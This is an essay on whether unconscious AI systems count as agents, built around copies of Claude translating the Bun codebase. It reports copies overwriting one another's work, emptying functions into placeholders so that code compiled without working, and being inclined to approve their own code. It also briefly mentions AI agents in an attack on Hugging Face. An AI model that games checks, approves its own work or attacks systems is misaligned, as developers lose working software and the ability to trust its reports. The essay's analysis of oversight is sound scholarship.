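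A further condition is some unity of purpose. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' good opinion. If he weighs these goals differently from one moment to the next, he will keep undoing what he has just achieved. Shea argues that agents need ways of preventing this, and need them more as they get better at pursuing complicated goals. He treats coherence as a matter of degree and notes that people are often incoherent too.

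The copies of Claude that discarded one another's changes were not coherent as a group. They worked together only after Sumner banned the commands that caused this, so their unity came at least partly from him. But any single copy may still have been an agent, just as office workers who keep overwriting a shared document are all agents even if the office as a whole is not.

The placeholders are a better test of a single copy. If the copy had the goal of producing a working program, it undermined that goal by emptying the functions. If its only goal was to make the code compile, it acted coherently but had been given the wrong goal. We can't tell which is true from the code alone, so Shea's condition gives researchers a reason to look at how a system stores and compares its goals.

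Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose a wider set of conditions. They describe agency in terms of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do
- having goals and directing its resources towards them
- estimating the value of the available options
- choosing and starting a course of action
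- planning over time and monitoring itself
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

None of the seven capacities is described in terms of experience, although Chai and Railton add that more sophisticated agency also involves emotion. They are willing to call a sponge larva an agent, because it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room also counts. Both have only some of the capacities, and to a small degree.

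The copies of Claude probably did best on planning and correcting errors, and worst on independence. Sumner set the goal and watched the work for most of the 11 days, changing the instructions when something went wrong. The philosopher Sven Nyholm would describe this as a collaboration that a human starts and supervises. List replies that a system may be an agent only while it is carrying out a task, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant for part of the year. That seems right, since an employee who starts tasks only when asked can still do them.

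Independence can also change quickly. Piirainen quotes a later remark by Sumner that most proposed changes to Bun now come from "Claude prompting Claude". This arrangement makes it harder to attribute each change to a human request, but it isn't evidence about whether either copy feels anything.

### Three ways of speaking

Sumner writes, "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted." He compares it to a human programmer, who may be too eager to approve her own work, and for this reason he had separate copies review the code. His remark can be read in three ways.

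Calling Claude an agent without qualification suggests that it wants acceptance in the way the programmer does. Many people will take this to include feeling hope or impatience, but nothing in the translation of Bun is evidence that Claude has such feelings.

If we call an unconscious AI system an agent in a functional sense, we mean that some state inside it plays the role that wanting plays in a person, such as directing its choices towards getting its code accepted. This claim could be false. For example, researchers might find that a copy of the system approves code the system wrote only because it repeats the reasoning that produced the mistakes, and that nothing in it represents acceptance.

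If we say only that the system behaves as if it wanted the code accepted, we predict its behaviour and leave open what produces it. That prediction was enough for Sumner to decide on separate reviewers. Similarly, in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described what seemed to have motivated OpenAI's agents in the attack on the company Hugging Face. We can use that description without deciding whether the agents felt anything.

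"As if" talk is the safest choice when we know only how a system behaves. If researchers find states that represent a goal and show that changing them changes the behaviour, "as if" becomes too cautious and the functional sense is more accurate, though it still doesn't imply experience. A person who thinks that all content comes from experience will prefer "as if" whatever researchers find.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle which description is best. List cites research by Astobiza (2024) on whether people believe that machines have minds and free will, and takes the results to show that they generally don't. People might think free will requires feelings, or they might only think today's machines are too rigid. Even if people link agency to consciousness, they may be describing the agents they know best, who are all conscious.

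### What depends on the answer

An AI system may have to be an agent to be blamed, but being an agent isn't enough. List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought, which most animals largely lack. Himma would also require consciousness. Semler would not, but accepts that some kinds of praise would be out of place for an unconscious agent, such as praise meant to make the agent happy.

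Moral status, meaning that a being deserves consideration for its own sake, is separate from agency. Semler points out that if such consideration requires consciousness, a machine could have moral duties without anyone having duties to it. If Chalmers is right about his Vulcans, a conscious being that feels no pleasure or pain could deserve protection. Calling the copies of Claude agents in a functional sense does not make it wrong to switch them off under either view.

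The answer could also affect which decisions people should hand over to AI systems. In the thesis, Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to current AI systems, even if their output is accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. On this view, it matters whether a machine that sentences a criminal is acting. If an unconscious machine were a moral agent, it might still be unsuitable as a judge, but its critics would have to explain what a judge's feelings contribute to sentencing.

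Much of what people need to do about AI systems doesn't depend on whether an unconscious system can be called an agent. The translation introduced 19 known faults into Bun, one of which made the program crash when it read certain text with an odd number of bytes. That crash was just as bad for a developer whether or not the copy that wrote the code was an agent.

People can also oversee an AI system without first deciding whether it acts or merely behaves. Some of Bun's tests could use up a computer's memory or fill its disk, so Sumner put technical limits on what they could use after finding that he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". Chai and Railton warn that giving a system more independence reduces human control, whether it is driving a car or trading shares. We can judge that risk by what the system can do and how well people can stop it.
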